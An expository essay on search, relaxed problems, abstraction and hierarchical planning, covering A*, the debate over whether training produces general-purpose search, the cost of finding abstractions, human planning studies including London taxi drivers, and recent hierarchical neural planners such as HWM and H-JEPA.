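Researchers call the easier puzzle a *relaxed* problem because it drops one of the rules. Dropping a rule can't make the shortest solution longer, since every solution to the original problem is still allowed. The length of the shortest relaxed solution therefore never overestimates the length of the shortest original one. Similarly, the straight-line distance to a city never overestimates the driving distance, because a car that could ignore the roads would take the straight line.

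The usual method for searching with such estimates is A*, an algorithm from 1968:

1. For each partial plan, add the cost so far to the estimated cost of the rest.
2. Take the partial plan with the lowest total and extend it by one step in every possible way.
3. Repeat this until the plan with the lowest total is a complete one.

The result is optimal. Suppose a driver has a complete route of 38 kilometers, and the only other candidate has covered 10 kilometers and is still 30 kilometers from the goal in a straight line. The second route must be at least 40 kilometers long, so the driver can discard it without knowing where its roads lead. When A* stops, every remaining candidate can be ruled out in the same way. This argument would fail if the estimate could be too high, because a route with an estimated total of 40 kilometers might take only 35.

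The proof of optimality also explains why A* can require so much computation. A* has to examine every partial plan it reaches whose estimated total cost is lower than that of the best solution, since any of them might lead to a lower-cost solution. A perfect estimate lets the search go straight to the goal, while an estimate that is always zero gives it no guidance. In between, a better estimate can greatly reduce the number of plans to examine, but that number usually still grows exponentially with the length of the solution.

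Computing the estimate takes work too. Pearl points out that relaxed problems aren't always easier. If the tiles in the 8-puzzle could also jump diagonally, solutions would be shorter, but the planner would have more moves to consider at every step. Marco Valtorta proved in 1984 that if a planner computes its estimates by unguided search in a relaxed problem with the same states, it examines at least as many states in total as it would without the estimates. The planner can still save work if there is a shortcut for computing the estimate, like adding up distances, or if the relaxed problem merges many states into one.

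*Pattern databases*, which Joseph Culberson and Jonathan Schaeffer introduced in the 1990s, are tables computed in advance. The planner ignores some of the pieces, solves the problem for every possible arrangement of the others, and stores the length of each solution. In 1997 Korf used this method to find the first optimal solutions to randomly scrambled Rubik's Cubes. One table contained the exact number of moves needed to solve the eight corner pieces, and two more did the same for six edge pieces each. For each position, his program looked up all three numbers and used the largest. It couldn't add them, because a single turn moves both corners and edges, so the sum could count the same turn more than once and be too high.

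The typical solution was about 18 moves long. A complete search up to 16 moves examined an average of 9.5 billion positions and took almost four hours. Searching up to 17 moves took about two days, and Korf estimated that 18 would take almost four weeks. The tables made the 18-move search roughly a hundred million times smaller, but each additional move still multiplied the work by 13. His 1985 program had solved any cube almost immediately, but with much longer solutions.

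Planners often give up the guarantee for this reason. When a goal has several conditions, a planner can estimate the cost of achieving each one separately and then use either the largest cost or the sum. The largest is never too high. The sum can be, because it may count the same action twice, but Zhi-Xuan, Tenenbaum and Mansinghka (2022), in *Abstract Interpretation for Generalized Heuristic Search in Model-Based Planning*, describe it as generally much more informative. If a courier has three parcels for addresses ten minutes away in different directions, the largest cost is ten minutes, which covers only one delivery, while the sum is thirty.

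A planner can also accept a weaker guarantee to save time. If an estimate is never too high and A* multiplies it by 1.2, the resulting plan is at most 20% worse than the best one. The inflated estimate makes partial plans that are far from the goal look worse, so the planner spends less time on them and often finishes much sooner. This is near-maximizing with a margin chosen in advance, although the amount of time saved is not guaranteed.

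Every guarantee in this kind of search is relative to the planner's full model, which has to include all the details that the relaxed problem leaves out. A guide can therefore help an agent that knows how the world works but lacks the time for an exhaustive search, though it can't supply a detail that the full model also lacks, such as the courier's lamp.

### Will trained systems learn to search this way?

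Pearl suggested that people also find their rules of thumb by consulting simplified models, which would explain why most of the guides they invent never overestimate. Wentworth makes a related prediction about AI. He argued in August 2022 that training is likely to produce *general-purpose search*, a process that accepts a goal from a wide range and returns a plan for achieving it. His argument has three main steps:

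1. **Training favors compact solutions.** A system that meets many different problems can handle them with one general procedure, which takes less space to store than a separate solution for each.
2. **Useful guides are general too.** Straight-line distance helps a driver reach almost any destination. Relaxation can also produce new guides for new problems, so a planner doesn't need a designer to supply them.
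3. **Search uses itself.** To plan a trip from Los Angeles to Seattle, it helps to find a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento. A procedure that can take any start and goal can solve this smaller problem as well.

Wentworth was replying to *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, an essay from earlier the same month. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, improves a network through many small adjustments to its numerical parameters. The essay accepts that search is a compact way to describe good behavior, but argues that a short description can take a very long time to run. A network has a fixed budget, perhaps 50 sequential steps of 100 million multiplications each. The more of that budget it uses to compare possible plans, the less it has left for computing a good action directly. And since modern networks have so many parameters, gradient descent does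 little to favor the shorter program.

The two sides disagree partly about what "search" means. The essay uses it for a process that evaluates many candidates before choosing one, as A* does, and considers a process less search-like the fewer candidates it evaluates. Wentworth uses it for any general method of solving problems, and he agrees that comparing complete plans one by one is wildly inefficient. He thinks people mostly work with constraints, subproblems and abstractions. In the comments, the essay's author accepts this description of human problem-solving but would not call it very search-like.

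They also disagree about what training favors, and neither offers an experiment that would settle it. The essay makes an exception for problems with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes, where a network might learn to search. Its argument from a fixed budget has become weaker since 2022. The limit on steps applies to one pass through a network, but many current language models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which takes thousands of passes. This gives them room to search, but doesn't show that they do so by the general method Wentworth describes.

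Even if Wentworth is right, trained systems won't necessarily maximize. In his example, a traveler wants to get home a few days before Christmas without spending too much time or money. The traveler solves the hard part first, adjusts the plan until it meets the remaining constraints, and then stops. The traveler is satisficing, but A* can use the same relaxations to find an exact optimum. Similarly, the two algorithms of Marthi and colleagues share a hierarchy and its bounds, and differ mainly in when they stop.

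## What it costs to find a good abstraction

In most of the examples so far, a designer chose the doors, the merged states or the subgoals. Requiring the agent to choose them itself raises what we can call the *regress objection*. A simplification is good if it leads to a good plan, so the agent seems to need the plan before it can recognize the simplification. It could use a second, cruder simplification to look for the first, but then it has to find that one too. If finding the right simplification is as hard as solving the problem, abstraction doesn't reduce the total work.

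Some of the earlier results support this objection. Hutter's map depends on the optimal action values, and Abel and colleagues solved each of their test problems before merging its states. Finding some abstraction is easy, so the objection is about finding good ones. Knoblock's ALPINE built its hierarchies in seconds, but for a row of 40 lamps it may produce the hierarchy that takes two million actions instead of the one that takes 40.

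### Choosing options can be harder than planning

Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time*, studied how hard it is to choose the best options for a planner that uses value iteration. They considered two problems. The first is to find the smallest set of options that lets the planner finish within a given number of sweeps. The second is to choose a fixed number of options so that the planner finishes in as few sweeps as possible.

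They mostly considered *point options*, which start in one particular state and end in another. Without some such restriction, the best option is the one that follows the optimal policy all the way to the goal, which is a useless answer because finding that option is the same as solving the problem.

Both versions are NP-hard, and the proof relies on a classic problem called set cover. For example, suppose a company wants to serve five districts from as few depots as possible. One site could serve districts 1, 2 and 3, another could serve 3, 4 and 5, and so on. With many sites and districts, it is very hard to find the smallest set of depots that serves every district.

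Jinnai and colleagues turn this puzzle into a planning problem. Each district becomes a state three steps from the goal, and the first step leads to a site that could serve it. Value iteration therefore needs three sweeps to get the districts' values right. If the planner adds an option that jumps from a site straight to the goal, two sweeps are enough for every district the site serves. Finding the fewest options that let the planner finish in two sweeps therefore also finds the fewest depots.

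Value iteration, by contrast, solves the original planning problem in time that grows only polynomially with the number of states. So in the worst case, choosing the best options is harder than planning without any. Jinnai and colleagues tried every possible set of options to find the best ones in small grids, including an 11-by-11 grid divided into four rooms. In ten minutes they could find the best sets of up to four options. Planning a route in such a grid without options takes a few thousand updates, which a computer completes in a fraction of a second.

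An agent might settle for a set of options that is nearly the best. If actions have predictable outcomes, an efficient algorithm can find a set that exceeds the smallest sufficient one by a factor of at most about the logarithm of the number of states. This factor is roughly ten for 10,000 states. If outcomes are uncertain, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result much better than including every candidate option, given a standard assumption in complexity theory. Adding options one at a time, most useful first, doesn't always find the best set either. In one example with six states, the best single option is not part of the best pair.

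Even the efficient algorithms take more computation than solving the original problem, so Jinnai and colleagues recommend them only for evaluating faster heuristics. One such heuristic places options at *bottlenecks*, states that many shortest paths pass through. In the four-room grid, the bottlenecks were close to where the best options start.

Merging states is similarly hard. Jinnai and colleagues cite a proof by Even-Dar and Mansour (2003) that it is NP-hard to find the smallest set of merged states that keeps the loss of value below a given limit. An efficient algorithm solves an approximate version that relaxes both the size and the loss.

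Good abstractions are hard to find partly because similarity is not transitive. Suppose three states are worth 10, 11 and 12, and the agent may merge states whose values differ by at most 1. It can group the middle state with either of the others, but it cannot group all three. When every state has several action values, the agent can face a vast number of such choices. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* introduces a class of *transitive* abstractions, for which an agent can compute the best grouping efficiently. Rounding all values to a fixed grid, as Hutter did, is transitive because two states that round to the same numbers as a third also match each other, but the agent still needs the values before it can round them.

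These results concern the worst case, and a building with obvious doors is far from it. They also mostly concern finding the best abstraction, while an agent that wants to save time only needs one that is good enough. So in practice the agent will often satisfice when it chooses an abstraction, even if it then looks for the best plan that abstraction allows.

### Spreading the cost over many tasks

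The main reply to the regress objection is that an agent can find an abstraction once and use it for many tasks, which is called *amortization*. Finding the abstraction may take far more computation than solving one task, but far less than solving a thousand.

For an abstraction to save more computation than it took to find, it has to suit a whole family of tasks. *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* (Solway, Diuk et al., 2014) mathematically defines the best hierarchy for any set of tasks as, roughly, the one that allows the most compact description of optimal behavior across all of them. If two rooms share a single door, every trip from one to the other includes a walk to that door, so describing the walk once and reusing it makes the overall description shorter. The definition can be used to judge hierarchies, but it doesn't offer a way to find one with little computation, because applying it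 requires knowing the optimal behavior.

Brunskill and Li (2014), in *PAC-Inspired Option Discovery in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that faces a series of tasks and summarizes its past experience as options. They published the first formal analysis of how options affect *sample complexity*, the amount of experience an agent needs to learn a task. They used it to work out how much options can reduce the experience a lifelong learner needs, and they designed an algorithm that looks for the options that minimize the total experience needed across all tasks. However, an agent that needs much less experience could still need more computation.

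Choosing the best options for a family of tasks is still NP-hard, as Jinnai and colleagues also proved. Amortization therefore leaves the difficulty of the search as it was and divides the cost among more tasks. Whether this is enough depends on a simple calculation. If finding the abstraction costs *D*, and planning a task costs *C* without it and *c* with it, the agent breaks even after

N = D / (C − c)

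tasks.

The delivery robot in the building with 100 different rooms needs about two million updates to plan one delivery with single steps. With options for reaching the doors, it needs about 6,000 updates per delivery, which is 1,994,000 fewer. Working out these options takes 800,000 updates once the robot knows where the doors are.

Suppose the robot has no concept of a door and has to discover which cells matter. It plans 20 practice deliveries using single steps. Value iteration finds the best route to the goal from every cell, so the robot can count how many routes pass through each cell, and the doors stand out for their high counts. This practice takes 40 million updates, and the options bring the total to 40.8 million.

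| How the robot finds its abstraction | Cost of finding it (updates) | Saving per delivery (updates) | Deliveries needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 practice deliveries | 40.8 million | 1,994,000 | 21 |
| 20 practice deliveries, but the abstraction saves only a tenth of the work | 40.8 million | 200,000 | 204 |
| 20 real deliveries that it had to plan anyway | 0.8 million | 1,994,000 | 1 |

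In the first row, the robot breaks even after about as many deliveries as it practiced, because using the doors lets it plan later deliveries with almost no computation. A faster planner would hardly change this, since it would also reduce the computation needed for practice. The last row contains the best answer to the regress objection. The robot has to solve some problems before it can find a good abstraction, but if it had to solve them anyway, the search adds almost no computation.

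This answer works only if the agent can solve the early tasks without the abstraction. A robot can plan 20 deliveries the slow way, but no one can play 20 perfect games of chess to find out which features of a position matter. For such problems, an agent has to learn from smaller versions of the task or from imperfect solutions, and an abstraction that fits those may not fit the real task.

### When the world changes before the cost is recovered

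An agent that needs 21 deliveries to break even spends more computation than it saves if the building changes after ten. Suppose that after each delivery there is a fixed chance *q* that the layout changes and the abstraction becomes useless. The abstraction then lasts 1/*q* deliveries on average. The robot in the first row of the table therefore saves computation on average only if *q* is below about 1 in 20, and the robot in the second row only if *q* is below about 1 in 200.

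Most changes are less drastic. If the owners rebuild the inside of one room and leave its doors where they were, the robot only has to replan that room, which takes about 8,000 updates. Near-decomposability helps here too, because a change in one part of the world leaves most of the abstraction intact. In a world where everything affects everything else, the robot might have to start again after each change.

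The tasks can also change while the building stays the same. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* gives a guarantee for its second class of abstractions. An agent that has seen enough tasks from a distribution can be confident that its merged states will suit most later tasks from that distribution. The guarantee no longer applies if customers start to ask for deliveries only while a certain window is open, because the distribution has changed. People will probably give a more powerful robot more varied work, as Simon's scissors metaphor suggests, and each abstraction may then be useful for fewer tasks.

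The agent may also fail to notice that something has changed. The courier that learned in summer to ignore the lamp still plans quickly in winter, but often takes the wrong road. The break-even formula doesn't include this loss, because it counts only computation. To decide whether an abstraction is worthwhile, we have to measure the quality of plans and the effort of planning on the same scale.

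### How people simplify a maze

Psychologists have used such a scale to study human planning, the best-measured case of an agent that finds its own simplifications. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, call a simplified version of a task a *construal*. In their example, someone pulls a coffee table across a living room. If their construal includes the table but not the couch behind them, they choose a path that seems clear and back into the couch.

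According to their theory of *value-guided construal*, people choose the construal with the highest value of

U(plan) − (number of details included).

U(plan) is the value of the plan when the person carries it out in the real task. So even if a construal leaves out the couch, its value depends on how well the plan works in the real living room, which contains the couch.

The experiments used mazes on an 11-by-11 grid, most with seven obstacles. A construal loses one point for each step of the route and one for each obstacle it includes. Suppose the shortest route takes 12 steps and a person can find it by considering only two of the obstacles. This construal is worth −12 − 2 = −14. A construal with all seven obstacles leads to the same route but is worth only −19. If the person ignores all seven, the plan runs into one of the two important obstacles, which lowers the value by far more than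 the two points gained by leaving them out.

In the first experiment, 161 participants each solved 12 such mazes. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. Participants were generally more aware of the obstacles that the theory predicted they would include. In a second experiment with 162 participants, the obstacles disappeared after the first step, so people had to plan the route in advance. The theory again predicted their ratings.

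A third experiment, with 156 participants, used mazes with obstacles that affected the choice of route but lay far from the best route. A person who remembers only what is near the path would forget these obstacles. Half of the participants had to say which of two locations had contained an obstacle, and the theory predicted both their accuracy and their confidence.

People might remember certain obstacles because they are easy to see or because the route passes them, so Ho and colleagues ran two control experiments that required no planning. In one, 88 new participants saw the same patterns as part of an unrelated task. In the other, 80 others followed a trail of crumbs along a route that an earlier participant had taken. After the researchers accounted for the controls' answers, the theory still helped predict the planners' memories. The coefficient for accuracy fell only slightly, from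 0.65 to 0.58, but the coefficient for awareness fell from 0.175 to 0.054. The accuracy results are therefore the stronger evidence that planning itself shapes what people notice.

Ho and colleagues also compared their theory with ten alternatives. One was that people search through sequences of moves in the full maze and remember the obstacles they encounter along the way. Such a search would mostly draw attention to obstacles near the start. Value-guided construal helped explain all nine measures of attention and memory, even when the statistical model included the ten alternatives.

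The evidence that people fit their simplifications to the task is therefore good. Ho and colleagues describe the balance people strike as optimal, but by a standard that penalizes mental effort. If considering each of seven obstacles carries a one-point penalty, the best construal could in principle lead to a route that scores up to seven points worse than the shortest. Someone could thus be optimal by this standard and still fall well short of near-maximizing by an outside standard that counts only steps.

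The theory also doesn't answer the regress objection. A maze with seven obstacles has 128 possible construals. To make their predictions, Ho and colleagues had a computer plan with each construal and test each plan in the real maze, so it solved 128 planning problems to find the best way to simplify one. They don't claim that people do this, and they leave how people find a good construal to future research.

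*How do people see, simplify, and solve problems?* (2023), a summary for general readers, suggests that a person could start with the simplest construal and add details only as needed. In a maze, this means planning as if there were no obstacles, checking which ones the plan runs into, adding those and planning again. If three obstacles turn out to matter, the person makes at most four plans instead of 128.

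The simplified maze is a relaxed problem, so its shortest route is never longer than the shortest route through the real maze. If that route hits no obstacles in the real maze, it is the shortest route there too. The person then avoids the regress, because they have found the best plan without planning with the full maze.

The method works because the whole maze is visible and checking a route is much easier than finding one. It also requires that the missing details can only make a route worse. A courier that ignores the lamp and takes the ring road meets no obstacle and arrives on time, so it doesn't find out that the bridge was open and would have been faster.

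### Which subgoals people choose

People divide tasks as well as simplify them. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone walking from work to the post office, a trip they have rarely made. They may find it easier to walk to a familiar café first and continue from there, even if this takes a little longer.

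In their theory, the value of a subgoal depends on the length of the resulting route and on how long a planning algorithm runs to find it. The person chooses one set of subgoals for all the trips they might make in the same environment, so the theory includes amortization. It also implies that the right subgoals depend on how the person plans. In a simple grid, a subgoal halfway along the route reduced the work for two systematic search methods but increased it for a planner that moved at random, because that planner would often have reached the goal without passing through the subgoal.

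Correa and colleagues compared their theory with earlier ones on 11,117 networks of places and connections, then tested 806 people on 30 of them. Their theory fitted people's responses better than the two rival accounts of how an ideal planner should divide a task. But the best fit came from a simple rule of thumb, which is to choose places with high *betweenness centrality*, meaning that many shortest paths pass through them. These bottlenecks also worked well for Jinnai and colleagues' planner.

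The success of this rule suggests how people might avoid the regress. Counting shortest paths exactly requires finding the best route between every two places, which amounts to solving every possible task in the environment. But people can estimate which places are central from the trips they happen to make, much as the robot found its doors while making ordinary deliveries. Correa and colleagues showed that such rules can approximate their ideal, though this doesn't establish that people learn them this way.

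Solway and colleagues had earlier reported four experiments suggesting that people discover the best hierarchy without instruction. *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* describes the last of these, which used the Tower of Hanoi. Some positions in the puzzle are linked by two solutions of equal length, one of which crosses fewer boundaries between the regions of the best hierarchy. Participants preferred that solution. Their preference reveals how they organized the puzzle, but because both solutions were the same length, the experiment didn't measure how many extra moves people would accept for a simpler plan.

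Some people choose subgoals better than others. *Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning*, a study from June 2026, recorded where people looked on a map before they started to navigate. The best performers looked early at places from which they could later tell where all the goals were, while the weakest spent more of their attention on the first fork in the path.

### Planning across 26,000 streets

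London's licensed taxi drivers have to memorize the streets of central London and practice "calling out a run", naming every street and turn on the shortest route between two points. In *London taxi drivers exploit neighbourhood boundaries for hierarchical route planning*, Griesbauer, Fernandez Velasco and colleagues (2025) recorded 43 drivers doing this from memory in a network of more than 26,000 streets. The drivers had almost 20 years of experience on average and took about 1.8 seconds from one street name to the next.

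The researchers treated these pauses as a measure of thinking time. If drivers searched through possible sequences of streets, they should pause longer when more of the route lies ahead, but the distance across the network hardly affected the pauses. The pauses did depend on the boundaries of districts such as Soho and Mayfair, as one would expect if drivers first choose a route through districts and then fill in the streets. Drivers also paused longer before a turn.

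A companion study, *Expert navigators deploy rational complexity-based decision precaching for large-scale real-world planning* (Fernandez Velasco, Griesbauer and Brunec, 2025), examined the pause before drivers named the first street. It reports that drivers use this time to prepare decisions at distant points on the route, and that the complexity of the possible paths predicts which decisions they prepare. The study covered 315 runs (Champalimaud Foundation, *London taxi drivers have specialised human mental strategies*, 2025). The drivers seemed to settle the critical junctions first and then name the remaining streets quickly, which resembles Bacchus and Yang's advice to make the risky refinements early.

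Earlier evidence was less clear. In the 2008 study *The dynamic nature of cognition during wayfinding*, people described how they had planned their routes, and a hierarchy of goals and subgoals was not a dominant feature of those plans. Some said they first chose the region of the destination and then planned a route to it. Response times may reveal structure that people don't mention, but they are also less direct evidence.

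Fernandez Velasco points out that a simple search for a route of 30 streets would have to evaluate more than a billion sequences (2³⁰), even with only two choices at each junction. A driver could not do this mentally, but a planner can use far fewer steps even without a hierarchy. A breadth-first search that records which streets it has already reached examines each street at most once, so it needs at most about 26,000 steps. A computer can do this easily, but it is still far too many steps for a person who has a few seconds to answer.

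Taxi drivers are close to an ideal case for amortization, because they spend years learning one city, whose streets change slowly, and then use that knowledge for thousands of trips. Somebody who has just moved to London faces the same streets but has not yet learned the abstraction. The studies are therefore evidence of what people can do in a stable environment after long practice, and much weaker evidence of how they plan in an unfamiliar one.

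The pauses are also weak evidence of how good the routes are. A driver who settles the critical junctions first and names a street every 1.8 seconds could be calling out the shortest route or one that is ten percent longer. Checking this would require comparing the drivers' routes with the best ones on the map.

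## Hierarchies learned by neural networks

A robot with a camera has to divide up its environment without the named districts that help London's taxi drivers. Its images contain thousands of pixels, and it almost never sees exactly the same image twice, so it can't find doors by counting how many routes pass through each cell. It has to learn which differences between images matter, and where one step of a plan should end and the next begin.

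Neural networks can now learn both well enough to be useful. Early methods tended to lose the levels of their hierarchy during training, while several systems from 2026 keep them and plan much better as a result. But these systems still often fail tasks that a competent controller completes.

### Why early options collapsed

In 2017 Pierre-Luc Bacon, Jean Harb and Doina Precup introduced *option-critic*, a method that simultaneously learns a set of options and a rule for choosing among them. The designer chooses only the number of options. Training adjusts each option's internal policy and stopping rule to increase the agent's reward. Because the agent needs no separate search for good options, the method seemed to avoid the regress objection.

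In practice, the options often collapsed. Some ended after a single action, so the agent was again choosing one action at a time. In other cases, the agent used one option for the whole task and never used the rest. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) note in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* that methods of this family often end up with such degenerate options.

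A likely reason is that the reward doesn't favor long options. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) points out that when an agent can see the full state, a policy that makes a new decision at every step can be optimal. The interruption theorem of Sutton and colleagues similarly shows that an agent with correct values never loses by reconsidering its choice at each step. Long options save computation, but the agent isn't rewarded for this, so training can remove the hierarchy without reducing reward.

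Director, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues published in 2022, avoids this collapse by rewarding its two levels for different things. It learns a world model that compresses each camera image into a *latent state*, a list of numbers. A network called the manager receives the reward for the task and regularly picks a latent state as a goal. Another network, the worker, receives a reward only for getting close to that goal, whether or not this helps with the task.

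Director's manager and worker learn from the reward for a particular task, so a new task requires more training. Some later systems also set goals in a latent space but have no trained manager or worker. They learn only how the world responds to actions, and search for a plan when given a goal.

### Better plans or better practice

Before Director, similar agents had solved tasks on which flat learners made almost no progress. Nachum and colleagues studied why, using four tasks for a simulated four-legged robot, such as walking through a U-shaped corridor or pushing a block to a target. Every ten steps, the upper level of the best hierarchical system gave the lower level a new position to walk to.

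Hierarchy could have helped by making learning easier, because the upper level has fewer and simpler decisions to learn. Or it could have given the agent better experience to learn from, because a robot that walks toward random positions explores more of its environment than one that moves its joints at random.

To separate these explanations, Nachum and colleagues trained a "shadow" agent, an ordinary flat learner, on the experience that a hierarchical agent had collected. In all four tasks except the U-shaped corridor, it did about as well as the hierarchical agent, provided it learned from rewards added up over a few steps instead of one step at a time.

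They also varied the length of the upper level's steps, separately for learning and for collecting experience. For learning, the steps only needed to be longer than one action. For collecting experience, longer steps tended to improve results in three of the tasks. They then designed two simple exploration methods inspired by hierarchy, and flat agents using them performed about as well as hierarchical ones. They concluded that most of the benefit in these tasks came from better exploration.

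If the same were true everywhere, hierarchy would add little to the reply to Simon, because an agent would need it only while gathering experience. However, the agents in this study didn't plan. They learned networks that turn a situation directly into an action, which takes little computation with or without a hierarchy. To find out whether hierarchy also improves planning, researchers have to give a flat planner and a hierarchical one the same recorded experience, then let both search for a plan.

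### A slow model and a fast model

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), published in April by Wancong Zhang, Basile Terver and others, makes this comparison. Its system, HWM, receives a picture of the current situation and a picture of the goal. On a real robot arm, it works as follows:

1. **Compress the pictures.** A network turns both pictures into latent states.
2. **Plan with the slow model.** This model predicts the state at the end of a whole stretch of movement. Its actions are *macro-actions*, lists of four numbers that each summarize one such stretch. The planner looks for two macro-actions in a row that bring the predicted state as close as possible to the goal.
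3. **Hand down a subgoal.** The state that the slow model predicts after the first macro-action becomes the target for the next search.
4. **Plan with the fast model.** This model predicts the effect of one small arm movement at a time. The planner uses it to look for movements that lead to the subgoal.
5. **Act and repeat.** The arm makes the first movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the planner runs both searches again.

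Each search starts with random candidates, keeps the few that come closest to the target, samples new candidates near those, and repeats. For the slow model, the search tries 3,000 candidates in each of 15 rounds.

Both models learned from about 130 hours of robot recordings, without rewards. Their hierarchy is only partly learned. The network learned the meaning of the macro-actions, but the designers chose the number of levels and cut the recordings into stretches at random or fixed points.

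The table compares HWM with flat planners that use only a fast model. In Push-T, a simulated task, the planner must push a T-shaped block into a given position. The mazes are also simulated, and their layouts did not appear in training.

| Task | Flat planner | HWM |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm: pick up a cup and place it | 0% | 70% |
| Robot arm: pick up a box and place it | 0% | 60% |
| Robot arm: open or close a drawer | 30% | 70% |
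| Push-T, goal 25 steps away | 84% | 89% |
| Push-T, goal 50 steps away | 55% | 78% |
| Push-T, goal 75 steps away | 17% | 61% |
| Maze, goal 5–8 cells away | 100% | 100% |
| Maze, goal 9–12 cells away | 84% | 95% |
| Maze, goal 13–16 cells away | 44% | 83% |

In simulation, the largest gain was 44 percentage points, on the longest Push-T task. HWM also matched or beat the flat planner with as little as a third of the planning computation. Systems that learn a policy in advance did worse on the hardest tasks. The best of these, a hierarchical method called HIQL, succeeded in 20% of the longest Push-T tasks and 48% of the longest mazes.

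The gain in the longest mazes is less certain, because the flat planner succeeded 63% of the time in another comparison in the same paper, which would reduce the gain from 39 points to 20. Network size doesn't explain the results, since a flat model slightly larger than HWM's two models combined succeeded only 15% of the time on the longest Push-T task.

The flat planner could not move the cup because it searches for actions that make the scene resemble the goal picture. To fetch the cup, the arm first has to move away from its position in that picture, so the planner favors shortcuts that leave the cup behind. When the researchers gave the flat planner a picture of the arm grasping the object as an intermediate target, its success rate rose from zero to 80% for both the cup and the box. HWM also reached 80% with the same picture.

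This test is the best evidence that hierarchy can improve planning itself. The fast model had already learned enough to move the cup, but the planner lacked a suitable subgoal until the slow model supplied one nearly as good as a person's. The improvement can't have come from exploration, because the robot collected no new experience.

The slow model also makes better long-range predictions. To predict two seconds ahead, the fast model has to chain as many as 16 predictions, and their errors accumulate, while the slow model needs only one. The fast model is more accurate up to about one second ahead.

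HWM can still produce abstract plans that it can't refine, the problem Bacchus and Yang studied. If the macro-actions contain too few numbers, the slow model's plans don't work at all. If they contain too many, the plans may be valid but include subgoals the fast planner can't reach. Macro-actions of four numbers worked best for the robot arm.

Farebrother and colleagues provide similar evidence with a planner that also uses fixed recordings. They compared it with two systems that learn a hierarchy during training and don't search for a sequence of behaviors afterwards. When a robot arm had to arrange four cubes, their planner succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 9% and 0% for the learned hierarchies. So an agent seems to benefit from choosing its large steps when it plans, as well as from having them available.

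### Levels that drop different details

HWM's two models share one latent space, so the slow model has to predict all the details that the fast one uses. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, October 2026) removes this requirement by giving each level its own latent state, computed from the level below. Each level also predicts further ahead than the one below, usually twice as far. Training adjusts the states as well as the predictions, which encourages each level to drop details it can't predict that far ahead.

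One of their tests is Visual AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot has to walk to a place shown in a picture. The network's higher levels represent the robot's location but not how its legs are bent. The network has learned a state abstraction that merges situations with different leg positions, much as the delivery robot's designer left out the windows.

The table shows the average success rate for each number of levels, over 50 tasks per environment and three training runs. A one-level system is a flat planner.

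| Environment | One level | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual AntMaze | 18% | 39% | 73% | 63% |
| Four rooms with a moving distraction | 41% | 81% | 96% | 80% |
| Picking up and placing a cube | 32% | 47% | 60% | 55% |
| Push-T | 40% | 45% | 17% | 1% |

In the first three environments, each added level up to the third raised success and reduced the computation needed for planning. In Push-T, the third level was harmful, probably because higher levels need longer recordings to learn from and the Push-T recordings are short. The four-level system could use only 14% as many training clips as the flat one.

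Unlike a flat planner, H-JEPA divides the task into subgoals and measures distance to the goal in a more abstract space. Zhang and colleagues tested these two changes separately in Visual AntMaze. When they used flat search in the three-level system and changed only the measure of distance, success reached at most 22%. When they kept three levels of planning but made all the levels share one latent space, as in HWM, success was a little over half of H-JEPA's 73%. Neither change alone produced the full gain, so the two seem to work best together.

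A map of the distances helps explain why. In the lowest level's latent space, nearly every place in the maze is about equally far from the goal, so the search can't use these distances to measure the robot's progress until the robot is near the goal. At the higher levels, the distance rises smoothly along the corridors.

Higher levels dropped details selectively only in environments where some parts of the state changed much faster than others. In AntMaze, the four rooms and a test with a simulated humanoid, the fastest part changed at least three times as fast as the slowest. In the cube and Push-T tasks, the ratio was below two, and the higher levels kept nearly everything. This fits Simon's account of near-decomposable systems, in which fast changes within the parts matter little for the slow changes between them.

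However, the things that are easiest to predict may not be the ones the agent needs to know. Zhang and colleagues also trained their model on videos of real robot arms, filmed in many places. The scenery stays the same throughout each video, so it is easier to predict than the arm. A model trained only to predict represented the scenery but not the arm, and its plans were useless. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by also training the model to identify which action had led from one state to the next. With this change, a second level improved the plans, but they tested this only by comparing the planned movements with an expert's recorded ones, not by running the plans on a robot.

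The training data matters even when the planner never explores. In AntMaze, adding a second level did not help when the recordings showed only random wandering. The best two-level system learned its lower level from wandering and its upper level from purposeful walks, and it succeeded 67% of the time. Swapping the two kinds of recordings reduced its success rate to 2%.

### Hierarchies that guide exploration

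Other recent systems use hierarchy mainly to find rewards that a flat learner would miss. *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues, 2026) introduces an agent called AgentOWL. It receives a list of goals, such as touching a key in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, and learns an option for each.

AgentOWL describes the outcome of an option only by which goals on the list are satisfied when the option ends. A language model writes short programs that predict these outcomes, and the agent learns from experience how much weight to give each program. The programs need little data, partly because the agent initially assumes that an option usually changes only the goal it was built for. When the agent has no good option for a new goal, the language model suggests an easier goal to achieve first.

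The agent then learns a policy inside this abstract model and uses it to decide what to try in the real game. At first it follows this policy completely, then it gradually shifts to another policy learned from real experience, so errors in the model do not permanently limit what it can do.

In three video games and a block-stacking task, AgentOWL eventually mastered more goals than flat learners or a hierarchical learner without the abstract model. A goal counted as mastered when the agent succeeded in half of its last 100 attempts. Its options also combined well in new situations. After training on 15 starting arrangements of the blocks, AgentOWL succeeded in all 100 attempts on a sixteenth, compared with 73 for a flat learner.

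The agent needs a description of the objects on the screen instead of raw pixels, and it can fail at a hard goal if it hasn't first learned the easier ones that lead to it. Piriyakulkij and colleagues also acknowledge that their method uses more computation to reduce the experience an agent needs. That is useful when experience is hard to get, but it does not help an agent that is short of computation.

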